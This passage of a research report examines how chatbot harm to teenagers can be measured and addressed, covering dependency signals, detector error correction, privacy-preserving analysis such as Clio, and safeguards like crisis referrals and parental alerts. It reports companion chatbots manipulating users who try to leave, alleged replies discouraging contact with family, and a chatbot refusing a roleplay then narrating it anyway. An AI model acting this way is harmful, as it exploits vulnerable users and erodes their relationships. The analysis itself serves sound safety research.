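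These results may not hold for teenagers. The average age in the trial was 39.9, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, about an eighth of the time alleged for Adam Raine. The later Reddit studies include accounts of young people whose use had grown out of control, which the trial lacked, but they have no measurements. A trial that followed teenagers of known age, with their consent and their parents', could link such accounts to measurements.

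The most direct signal in a user's messages is a statement that the chatbot is their only confidant. In the 318-post study, some teenagers wrote that they told Character.AI things they could never tell anyone in real life. A classifier can find such a statement in one conversation, but a character may also say "you're all I have" in a story, and a user with plenty of friends may tell a chatbot one secret. The statement is stronger evidence when the account's history also shows the user mentioning friends less and less. Complaints about using the chatbot for longer than intended, such as "I was meant to stop at ten", are probably more useful, because they come close to the definition of dependency and few people would make them about schoolwork.

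### Unsuccessful goodbyes

A user who says goodbye but is still writing 20 minutes later shows a small sign of difficulty stopping. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of chatbot conversations for 60 common farewells, such as "gtg" and "talk to you later", and found at least one in 11.5% to 23.2% of the conversations. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in some of the longest chats, so the signal is available more often for heavy users, who matter most here.

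Searching for a list of 60 expressions takes little computation and needs only level 1 access, but it would also match goodbyes in fiction, such as a knight taking leave of his queen. A single goodbye after which the user keeps writing means little, since people remember things they wanted to ask. If a user says goodnight at eleven on most evenings and keeps writing until one, the failure to stop is a habit, which can only be detected with level 2 access.

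The chatbot may be part of the reason. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user 200 times on each of six companion apps. Each time, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
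| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% without Flourish, a wellbeing app the researchers had included as a contrast. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, demanding an answer, and describing the character as physically holding the user back. The chatbots did this after only four exchanges, so it wasn't a response to a long relationship. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave, so it is reasonable to treat pleading as a fault whoever the user is.

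The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 US adults. Participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, chose a goodbye message and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the polite farewell did. After the polite farewell, participants sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds.

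The teaser was the most effective reply and also the mildest. The chatbot that begged the user not to leave, claiming to exist solely for them, got only 0.93 more messages. A classifier for desperate or possessive language would catch the pleading but miss the teaser. To catch both, it should check whether the user has just said goodbye and whether the reply gives them a new reason to stay. This check would sometimes flag a harmless reply, such as a reminder about tomorrow's exam, so a reviewer would need to see how often a chatbot gives users new reasons to stay across many goodbyes.

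People who keep writing don't necessarily want to stay, either. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a chatbot's manipulative farewell. Three-quarters had repeated that they were leaving, and more than 40% had answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. Curiosity and anger explained some of the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't. A company that counts those messages as engagement would be treating people's attempts to leave as a success.

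The experiment tested adults in a single session, and 98 seconds does not amount to dependency, so it can't show whether hundreds of such replies over several months would make a teenager less able to stop. The September 2026 Reddit study offers some evidence that such replies affect young people. One user described a character that acted upset whenever the user said they would be away. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot.

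That second account resembles a more serious signal in the chatbot's replies, which is discouraging contact with other people. De Freitas and colleagues didn't count this, and the main evidence comes from the lawsuits, such as the allegation that ChatGPT told Adam Raine his brother knew only part of him. A classifier could look for replies that present the chatbot as a better listener than a named friend or relative, or that express disappointment when the user plans to see someone. It would need more context to judge some replies, because advice to stay away from a violent stepfather also discourages contact with family but may be the best response.

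### When companionship helps

Many teenagers value these conversations, and a monitor that treated attachment itself as harm would flag them too. In the September 2026 study, 1,553 posts were about the chatbot as an always-available source of support. One user tried out different pronouns in a chat and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit. Another practised romantic conversations, then found the confidence to tell a crush. Others used a story to describe panic that they couldn't explain directly. Some of these teenagers had no adult they could easily ask. Several accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing the rest.

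Some experimental evidence suggests that chatbots can relieve loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which companion chatbots did so, apparently because users felt heard. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness fell slightly after adjusting for time spent using the chatbot, but participants also spent less time with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause of either change.

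Teenagers' evidence of benefit has the same weakness as the evidence of harm, since it comes from people who chose to post. If we accept a post about lost sleep as evidence that chatbots can do harm, we should also accept one about a successful rehearsal as evidence that they can help. The same teenager can experience both, because a chatbot that helps a lonely 15-year-old through a bad month may be hard to give up afterward.

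OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to remain a tool for learning and creativity and "not a substitute for real-world relationships". Changes in the rest of a user's life as the chats continue would be a better test of its success than its figures on minutes per day, which can't show whether ChatGPT is replacing those relationships. Suppose two teenagers each spend an hour a day with a companion chatbot. One asks how to apologise to a friend and reports the next day that it went well. The other used to mention friends but now writes only about the character, and the longest nightly gap between her messages has fallen to five hours. A time limit would treat them alike, but a monitor with access to their chat histories would have reason to look more closely only at the second.

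## How can harm to teenagers be counted without identifying them?

A company can estimate how many teenagers write about suicide without identifying any of them. It can run a detector on a random sample of accounts and correct the count for wrong flags, even if there are many, provided it knows how often the detector makes mistakes. Helping a particular teenager is harder because the company has to find her account, and each wrong flag affects a real person. The detector in the earlier example, with 95% recall and 99% specificity, was right about only 12% of the users it flagged. Those flags would be a poor basis for contacting parents, but they could still give a usable estimate of the total.

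A count based on conversations can also include people who have told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025. She had discussed being suicidal with ChatGPT for months, but her therapist did not know, so no clinic's figures would have included her.

### What OpenAI has published

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates how often three kinds of distress appear among users of all ages. The categories overlap because one person can show signs of more than one.

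| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem, asked outside clinicians to review them, and estimated how often matching conversations occurred in real use. It did not publish the number of conversations it analysed or its system's recall and specificity. It called the work an initial analysis and warned that the estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change. In a footnote, it acknowledged that it had to allow some false flags because the cases are so rare.

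OpenAI does not say whether 0.15% is the share of users its system flagged or an estimate corrected for mistakes. If it is the flagged share, the system's specificity must be at least 99.85%, because at any lower specificity false flags alone would exceed 0.15% of users. Even with 99.9% specificity and 95% recall, the true share would be only about 0.05%.

The two suicide figures are also hard to reconcile. If the users in the 0.15% wrote as many messages as the average user, a third of their messages would have to concern suicide to make up 0.05% of all messages. They may write far more than average. Many of the messages may also come from people outside the 0.15%, since the message count includes implicit signs and the user count does not. In that case, more than 0.15% of users show some sign of suicidal thoughts each week.

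We also can't tell from a weekly rate how many people are affected in a year. The yearly share could range from about 0.15%, if the same users showed signs every week, to 7.8%, if they were different people each week. OpenAI could narrow this range by linking the weeks with a random code for each account, which is level 2 access.

None of these figures is specific to teenagers, and OpenAI does not appear to have updated them. NPR was still using the 0.15% rate in August 2026, applying it to 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people a week. The newer mental health results in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* concern the quality of replies, which could improve while the number of suicidal users stayed the same. OpenAI told reporters that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations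 about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model.

OpenAI's October 2026 figures on teenagers' use, from *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, do not appear to fill this gap. The Reuters account in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, includes no rate of suicidal signs or emotional attachment. OpenAI can evidently calculate weekly shares for teenagers, since its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a single week. The company could run the classifiers from its 2025 analysis on the same accounts.

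### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector flags some users correctly and others by mistake. If *p* is the true rate, the share of users it flags is:

flagged rate = recall × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests and call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

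The detector in the earlier example flagged 114,100 of 10 million users, or 1.141%. With 95% recall and 99% specificity, the corrected share is (0.01141 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00141 / 0.94, or 0.15%. This matches the true share, although most of the flags were wrong.

But it works only if the company knows the specificity very precisely. The table applies the formula to the same 1.141% with slightly different assumptions.

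| Specificity | Recall | Corrected rate | Users at risk among 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | 95% | 0.26% | 25,600 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.15% | 15,000 |
| 98.9% | 95% | 0.04% | 4,400 |
| 98.8% | 95% | Below zero | Impossible |
| 99% | 85% | 0.17% | 16,800 |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity removes more than two-thirds of the estimate, while a ten-point error in recall changes it by about an eighth. Very few people are at risk, so a small change in how often the detector wrongly flags everyone else affects the estimate more than a large change in how many at-risk people it finds. A negative estimate is still useful as a warning that the assumed specificity is too low.

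To measure a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a point either way, a company would have to check about 38,000 accounts that it knew to be harmless. There is a cheaper method. Reviewers can read a random sample of the flagged accounts, find the precision, and calculate:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

If reviewers read 1,000 flagged accounts and found 125 people at risk, the estimate would be 1.141% × 12.5% / 95%, or 0.15% again. With a sample of only 1,000, the margin of error would run from about 0.13% to 0.17%. This method would reduce privacy, because reviewers would read the intimate conversations of 1,000 people, 875 of whom were never at risk. Removing the names would not make those conversations much less intimate.

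The company could limit the intrusion by running the detector on the chats of a random one million of its 10 million users. Software would not have to examine the other nine million people's chats for this purpose, and sampling error would shift the corrected rate by only about 0.02 percentage points either way.

Changes in a rate are easier to measure than the rate itself. Suppose the true rate rose from 0.15% to 0.25%, raising the flagged share from 1.141% to 1.235%. A company that wrongly believed its specificity was 98.9% would calculate rates of 0.04% and then 0.14%. Both estimates are too low, but the increase of 0.10 percentage points is right because the same error affects both. This holds only while the detector and the mix of users stay the same. OpenAI warns that its tools evolve and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. Whenever it changes a tool,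 it could avoid much of this problem by running the old and new versions on the same week's conversations.

### A teenage rate when ages are uncertain

A company that wants to measure a separate rate of harm for teenagers often doesn't know which of its users are teenagers. ChatGPT's version for teenagers, for example, includes some adults misjudged as teenagers and excludes teenagers who registered as adults and weren't detected by age prediction.

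The company can still work out a rate for teenagers if it knows roughly how mixed each group is. Suppose 80% of the accounts in a "likely teen" group belong to teenagers, and 0.26% of the group show signs of harm. In a "likely adult" group, 5% belong to teenagers and 0.11% show signs. With *T* for the teenage rate and *A* for the adult rate:

0.80*T* + 0.20*A* = 0.26%

0.05*T* + 0.95*A* = 0.11%

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives 0.75*T* − 0.75*A* = 0.15%, so the teenage rate is 0.20 percentage points higher than the adult rate. Substituting that into either line gives 0.30% for teenagers and 0.10% for adults. A company that published only the likely-teen group's 0.26% would have understated the teenage rate, because that group includes some adults, whose rate is lower.

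This calculation assumes that teenagers at risk are as likely as other teenagers to be placed in the likely-teen group, but distress could easily make that untrue. OpenAI's age prediction uses when people chat and what they discuss, so a 15-year-old who stops sleeping, stops mentioning homework and starts writing about whether life has meaning may look older as she gets worse. Mathias Habib's questions about Nietzsche might have made him look like an adult student.

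Suppose there are one million likely-teen and four million likely-adult accounts, mixed as before. One million of the users are teenagers, and 3,000 of them are at risk. The right-hand column shows the case where half of those 3,000 look like adults, while the sizes and overall mix of the groups stay the same.

| | Distress doesn't affect estimated age | Half of at-risk teenagers look like adults |
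|---|---|---|
| At-risk teenagers in the likely-teen group | 2,400 | 1,500 |
| At-risk teenagers in the likely-adult group | 600 | 1,500 |
| Harm rate, likely-teen group | 0.26% | 0.17% |
| Harm rate, likely-adult group | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Calculated teenage rate | 0.30% | 0.18% |
| True teenage rate | 0.30% | 0.30% |

The calculated rate is 40% too low, and no one could detect the mistake from the two group totals alone. The rate could also be too high, because an adult who moves back in with her parents after a breakdown and complains about their rules might be mistaken for a teenager. Dependency is especially hard to count this way because late-night use could be both a sign of the harm and a clue to the user's age.

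A company could measure the mix of ages separately for flagged and unflagged accounts, but it would need to know the real ages of some flagged users, who may be the hardest to ask.

Detectors may also make more mistakes with one age group than another. If teenagers joke about dying more often than adults do, specificity might be 98.9% for them and 99% for adults. A company that used 99% for everyone would overestimate the teenage rate by about 0.11 percentage points, which is more than half the gap in the example.

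### From conversations to totals

These formulas need only totals, but somebody or something has to read the conversations to produce them. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, described an influential way of doing this without human readers in December 2024. The system in Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), *Clio*, works roughly as follows:

1. **Summarise.** A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants.
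2. **Remove identifying details.** The model's instructions tell it to leave private information out of its answers. A message from a girl at a named school who has slept badly since her parents' divorce might become "user describes poor sleep after a family separation".
3. **Group.** Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then puts similar ones together. Another model writes a title and short description for each group, again without private details.
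4. **Suppress small groups.** The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, so one person who writes a great deal can't form a group alone. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.
5. **Release totals.** Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group, but not the conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats with known topics. Clio sorted them into the right broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate test on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private data. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, which a large company could easily afford.

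Clio's main strength is finding patterns nobody has thought to look for. Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta both wrote about "shifting" in their journals. If many users of a companion app were writing about shifting into a character's world, a system like Clio might group those conversations before anyone had built a classifier for them. However, a pattern that appears in one conversation in 10,000 would appear only about 25 times in a sample of 250,000, so analysts would not see it if the minimum group size were 50.

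Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and saw only totals. The Oxford group studied how people feel while they use Claude, the closest of the three subjects to harm to teenagers. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes similar tools built by other providers. One system, Urania, offers a formal privacy guarantee.

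The automatic groups are a poor way to measure how common a harm is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives several reasons. Claude tends to name a problem when asked for one, so it will report harm in ordinary conversations if the question doesn't allow the answer "no issue". The instructions for describing groups favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, which can make a group sound worse than its typical conversation. Each conversation goes into only one group, although about 10% of those on Claude.ai cover several topics. A chat that was mostly about algebra, with one remark about wanting to die, could easily be grouped with other algebra chats. Two runs on the same data will also produce different groups.

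Anthropic validated Clio on topics, not on judgements about users' emotions, so the 94% accuracy figure doesn't resolve these problems. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends a fixed set of categories. A question about suicide could offer "no sign", "about someone else", "in the past", "current thoughts" and "current plan", and the software would count the answers. Some answers would be wrong, as with any classifier, so the company would still have to correct the counts for recall and specificity.

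### Adding noise to the totals

Suppressing small numbers doesn't always hide them. In an example from the Anthropic appendix, a group of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium". The "high" category is missing from the published figures, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation.

Differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction from giving a certain answer. Before publishing each total, the company adds random noise scaled to the most that any one person could change it, which is one if each user counts once. A common method then draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and a width of 1/ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Including or removing a particular girl's data changes the probability of publishing any given result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so a reader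 who sees the total learns almost nothing about whether she is in it.

With ε at 0.1, the noise changes a count by no more than about 30 in 95% of cases. The table shows how this affects counts of different sizes, assuming 0.15% of users are at risk.

| Users covered | True count | Noise, 95% of the time | Noise as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 15,000 | ±30 | 0.2% |
| 200,000 | 300 | ±30 | 10% |
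| 4,000 | 6 | ±30 | 500% |

The same amount of noise protects every count, so it would hardly change a national total but obscures small counts. A true count of six for one school district could be published as 25 or minus 10. The noise also obscures counts for groups that are small everywhere, such as 13-year-olds who speak a minority language. If such a group is at much higher risk than other teenagers, the published figures may never show it.

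Repeated publication weakens the guarantee. If someone appears in 52 weekly totals, each with ε at 0.1, their combined ε can reach 5.2, which can raise the factor from 1.11 to about 180. To keep ε at 0.1 for the whole year, the company would have to add 52 times as much noise each week, or roughly ±1,560. That much noise would be tolerable in a count of 15,000 but not in one of 300.

The amount of noise needed also depends on what the company counts. One teenager can add more than 100 to a count of crisis referrals, like the one California's SB 243 will require, and the noise would have to hide all of those referrals. Counting each user once requires less noise.

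Tamkin and colleagues did not use differential privacy for Clio because it is difficult to apply to written descriptions. The method adds random noise to numbers, so their reason doesn't apply to a harm rate calculated from counts in fixed categories.

Privacy is therefore a weak reason for withholding a national figure. Noise of ±30 is tiny compared with the detector's uncertainty, which in the earlier example moved the total from 15,000 to 4,400. But differential privacy protects only what the company publishes. The original chats remain on its servers, where employees or hackers might access them, and a court might order the company to hand them over.

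### Could someone recognise a teenager in the data?

Chatbot conversations can identify the person who wrote them even if they don't include a name. Suppose a girl mentions her brother's motorcycle accident, her part in the school musical and her father's job at the quarry. Thousands of people share any one of these facts, but her classmates could identify her from just two. Deleting names and addresses from her chats would leave all three facts in place, alongside whatever she had written about self-harm. Companies should therefore not publish "anonymised" teenage chats, even for research.

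Totals are much safer, but they can still expose people in a small enough group. If a company reported that all eight users in one village's youth club showed signs of self-harm, it would reveal that each of them did. Clio's definition of private information covers this, since it includes details that could identify a 100-person village or a 15-person business.

Anthropic asked a privacy lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the groups in its 2026 pilot. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source software project. To prevent such links, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group, which will also hide more of the rare harms.

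On a local copy of Clio, Annamalai and colleagues recovered private medical details from up to 65% of the invented chats they targeted. Anthropic considers attacks on the real system too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit assumed too weak an attacker, and that the protections may not hold without a formal guarantee. Their results concern written group descriptions, which is another reason to publish noisy counts from fixed categories instead.

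Counting dependency carries a privacy risk that counting suicidal statements doesn't, because dependency can only be measured over time. A company would have to follow the same accounts for weeks, and the longer the record, the more likely it is to be unique. Anthropic says that combining several of its studies would not help someone identify a user, because each study draws a new random sample, but that it would reconsider that assessment if it supported research over time. The company could reduce the risk by calculating one result per account, such as "longest nightly gap fell below six hours", then deleting the intermediate data and publishing only the total.

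### Who could check the totals?

A company that publishes its own harm rate has an interest in a low one, and could get it by narrowing a definition or overstating how many flags were false. Outside researchers could provide a check. In Anthropic's pilot, outside researchers chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome results, and Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. But Anthropic chose research groups it already knew, paid for the analysis on its own servers, and made the final decision on what data to share. It altered or removed fewer than 5% of the data groups in each study. These arrangements seem acceptable for a study of how people use Claude at work, but a count of suicidal teenagers that might be used in lawsuits would need an auditor chosen by someone other than the company.

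The pilot also showed how hard it is to check a total when nobody can read the conversations behind it. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic removed the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had made them misleading.

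An auditor could test the counting software without seeing any user's chats. The auditor could write several thousand conversations with known answers, including jokes, song lyrics, horror stories and veiled disclosures, and have the company run the software on them. Comparing the results with the known answers would give the software's recall and specificity. This would expose a badly broken detector, but invented conversations are usually tidier than real ones, so the figures would probably overstate the software's accuracy.

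Volunteers would provide more realistic evidence. Teenagers could agree, with their parents, to share their chats, confirm their ages and talk to a clinician, which would help with both corrections. But if the rate were 0.30%, a panel of 10,000 teenagers might include only about 30 at risk in a given week. Thirty cases would give a rough estimate of recall, which doesn't need to be exact. The same panel would measure a specificity of 99% only to within about 0.2 percentage points, too imprecise for the formula that depends on it. Teenagers who hide their chats from their parents would also be less likely to join. The panel would work best alongside a review in which a few trained clinicians estimated precision from randomly chosen flagged accounts. The clinicians would be bound to confidentiality and paid by someone other than the company.

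Regulators are probably in the best position to require this, since the FTC and Australia's eSafety Commissioner can already compel companies to answer questions. They could ask for each definition, the flagged rate, the estimated recall and precision with their margins of error, and the assumed share of teenagers in each age group. None of these figures identifies a user. The auditor would also need to confirm that it tested the same version of the software that produced the published count, because a small change in the threshold could shift specificity by a tenth of a point and change the result more than threefold.

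## What should follow a warning sign, and do current safeguards work?

A company can estimate how many users are at risk without contacting any of them, but once it flags an account, it has to decide what to do. The possible responses, listed in the table from least to most intrusive, range from changing the chatbot's next reply to calling the emergency services. Most of them would work for a user whose name and age the company doesn't know.

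| Response | What the company needs | Possible for an unknown user? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed reply | The current conversation | Yes |
| Crisis referral | The current conversation, and ideally the user's country | Yes |
| Break reminder | Timestamps, from all of an account's chats if the reminder is to reflect total use | Yes |
| Ending a roleplay | The current conversation, plus an estimated age if the scene would be acceptable for an adult | Usually |
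| Human review | Staff who may read private chats | Yes, but the reviewer can act only through the chatbot |
| Parental notification | A linked parent account with contact details | No |
| Emergency services | A name, phone number or precise location | Rarely |

The most detailed outside evidence on how these responses work comes from Common Sense Media. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT between July and September 2026, about half of them before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. ChatGPT generally didn't help users harm themselves, but it often left out crisis referrals and almost never alerted parents.

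### Changing the reply

Many safety tests count a refusal as the correct answer to a risky message, but people who work with vulnerable children often disagree. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. The researchers used records of real harm to children to develop 12 messages that a child might send, on subjects such as abuse, bullying and eating disorders. Each practitioner read two or three of the messages, with two chatbot replies to each.

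The practitioners considered refusal itself harmful, because a child who already believes that nobody will help could take it as confirmation. They preferred replies that acknowledged the child's feelings, asked about the situation before giving advice, and directed the child to a person who could help. They sometimes disagreed about who that person should be. One thought it dangerous to send a particular child to her mother, while another endorsed the same suggestion. The study reports what experienced people expect to help and did not measure what happened to children who received such replies. It also used single exchanges, although Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots' crisis replies got much worse in long conversations.

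ChatGPT now asks fewer questions, contrary to the practitioners' advice. Common Sense Media found that before the August launch, nearly all its replies to prompts that warranted a crisis resource contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the user felt faint. After the launch, only 13% did. The replies also became about half as long, which should help, since several practitioners said that children stop reading long answers. But their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. OpenAI may have updated the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new teenage settings may not explain all of these changes.

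When a chatbot asks fewer questions, a monitor also has less evidence to work with. If ChatGPT asks a user whether she has a plan, her answer may show whether she is having a passing thought or is in an emergency, and a classifier can use that answer without knowing who she is.

In another exchange, a tester described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget everything. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it still recommended speaking to an adult. Deleting information on request protects privacy, but it could let a frightened teenager erase the history that a level 2 monitor relies on. OpenAI could delete the user's words and keep a dated flag for a limited time, much as it already does with its safety summaries.

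### Offering a crisis referral

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists read Common Sense Media's 390 mental health prompts and decided that 201 warranted a crisis resource. The testers then ran the prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds before and after the launch. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts included each kind of help.

| The reply included | Before launch | After launch |
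|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26% of the warranted referrals, or about 52 prompts, up from 23% before. That difference is about six prompts and could be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance because it amounts to about 20 prompts. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm prompts, although 88% of replies to the suicide and self-harm prompts still included some resource.

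The 26% includes replies that only encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult. One of the practitioners whom Cha and colleagues interviewed would have put that advice first. It gives a teenager some help, but a hotline would be more useful if she has no such adult or if it is two in the morning.

Chatbots can offer crisis resources too often. ChatGPT offered one in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists thought none of them warranted it. A teenager who sees a helpline number after every question about concentration may stop noticing it before she needs it.

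The wording of a referral can also put a child off. A practitioner told Cha and colleagues that a child who doesn't recognise an adult partner as an abuser wouldn't call a line with "national sexual assault" in its name. The practitioner also thought that telling children that school staff must report abuse would probably scare them out of asking for help. This is another weakness of counting referrals, as California will do, because the count includes referrals that put children off. A company could learn more by also counting how many users tapped the number, which requires no identity data.

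### Suggesting a break

In July 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers who spent a long time in ChatGPT would receive more frequent reminders to take a break. According to Geo News, OpenAI reported in October that users took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder appeared.

This figure can't show how well the reminders work, because some of those users would have stopped anyway. OpenAI could find out by withholding the reminder from a random sample of long chats. If 45% of users stopped with a reminder and 40% without one (invented figures), the reminder would have led only one user in twenty to stop.

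The figure also doesn't include heavy users who never saw a reminder. Common Sense Media's testers sent nearly 2,000 prompts to ChatGPT for Teens and saw two reminders, both in chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions in which they spread almost 400 prompts over several chats. ChatGPT apparently measures the length of each chat instead of the time a teenager spends in the app, so a user who opened a new chat for every subject could continue all evening without a reminder. Adding up the time across chats would require level 2 access but not a name or an age.

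A parent with a linked account can set Quiet Hours, which block ChatGPT at chosen times. That would be a sensible response to a teenager losing sleep, but testers got around the block by changing the device's time zone.

### Ending a roleplay

In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined, among other questions, how a roleplay should end. Eleven people aged 13 to 21 donated 253 of their Character.AI conversations, from which the researchers chose eight excerpts. After five pilot interviews, they showed four of the excerpts to each of eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology.

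Twelve participants accepted romantic roleplay by minors under some conditions, such as a small age gap between the user and the character, while six rejected it for anyone under 18. Participants strongly agreed that sexually explicit scenes were wrong for all minors. But they disliked abrupt refusals, which they thought could frustrate teenagers or make them curious enough to look elsewhere. They preferred a "soft stop", in which the character changes direction within the story, for example by remembering a duty and leaving the room.

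A soft stop seems suitable for a love scene that is going too far, but it is much less suitable after a statement about suicide, because a reply in character treats the user's disclosure as part of the story. The chatbot should instead step out of the story and ask the user about it directly.

After a warning sign, the chatbot also has to stop acting out the scene. When Common Sense Media's testers asked ChatGPT to act out a scene with a character who threatens to harm herself, it refused and then narrated the scene in its next sentence. A monitor that recorded only the refusal would count this as a success, so it also needs to check whether the rest of the reply and later replies return to the scene.

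OpenAI can end a conversation or temporarily suspend an account. Its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes both steps as responses to serious concerns about violence or harm to others, not to self-harm. This distinction is reasonable given the practitioners' objections to refusal. Cutting off a suicidal user may remove the only help she is using that night, so ChatGPT should refuse the dangerous request but keep talking.

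### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, which took effect in November 2025, was a much broader response. It depends on the user's age regardless of what they write, so a 17-year-old who writes harmless detective stories loses the feature, while a 14-year-old whom the company believes to be an adult keeps it.

The main advantage is that minors whose age the company knows can't have the conversation at all, so no classifier has to recognise a veiled reference to suicide or a scene that is turning sexual in their chats. The company still has to monitor its adult accounts.

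There is little evidence about the ban's effect. Character Technologies does not appear to have published how many minors lost access, how many returned as adults, or whether messages about self-harm became less common. Even a fall in such messages would be hard to interpret, because some teenagers may have moved to other apps. Kentucky's lawsuit over romantic scenarios in the Stories feature suggests that the ban left a gap, but the state has yet to prove this. Yu and colleagues conducted their interviews before the ban, so the interviews cannot show its effect.

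Ending chats suddenly may also cause harm. Some teenagers in the Reddit studies were distressed when Character.AI removed features, and a user who relied on a character for support could react badly to losing it. Before closing chats, a company could offer extra support to users whose accounts were recently flagged for self-harm or dependency.

### From parental controls to ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI took a different approach, keeping teenagers on ChatGPT and adding safeguards in stages:

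- **29 September 2025:** OpenAI introduced parental controls, with alerts about possible self-harm.
- **January 2026:** It began using age prediction to find teenagers among its users.
- **July 2026:** It added alerts for parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence.
- **18 August 2026:** It launched ChatGPT for Teens and announced alerts about eating disorders.
- **10 September 2026:** The eating disorder alerts started working, according to Common Sense Media.

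Common Sense Media (2025) had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers less than a month after the parental controls appeared.

OpenAI's software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people then reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the linked parent by email, text message and push notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI admits in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that some alerts will be mistaken, but argues that this is better than staying silent. The company aims to send an alert within an hour.

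According to OpenAI's help page, reviewers also check concerns about disordered eating before an alert goes out, but cases of violence may follow a different process. Parents don't receive alerts about sexualised roleplay or dependency. Of the three harms in the lawsuits, only self-harm would lead ChatGPT to notify anyone.

Alerts reach only families who have linked their accounts. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it at any time, though OpenAI then tells the parent. In August, Torney and Radesky listed three open questions: how many accounts are linked, how long alerts take to arrive, and how many alerts are missed. The number of linked accounts could matter most. If one in five teenagers in danger had a linked account, a system that caught 90% of emergencies on those accounts would reach the parents of only 18% of all teenagers in danger.

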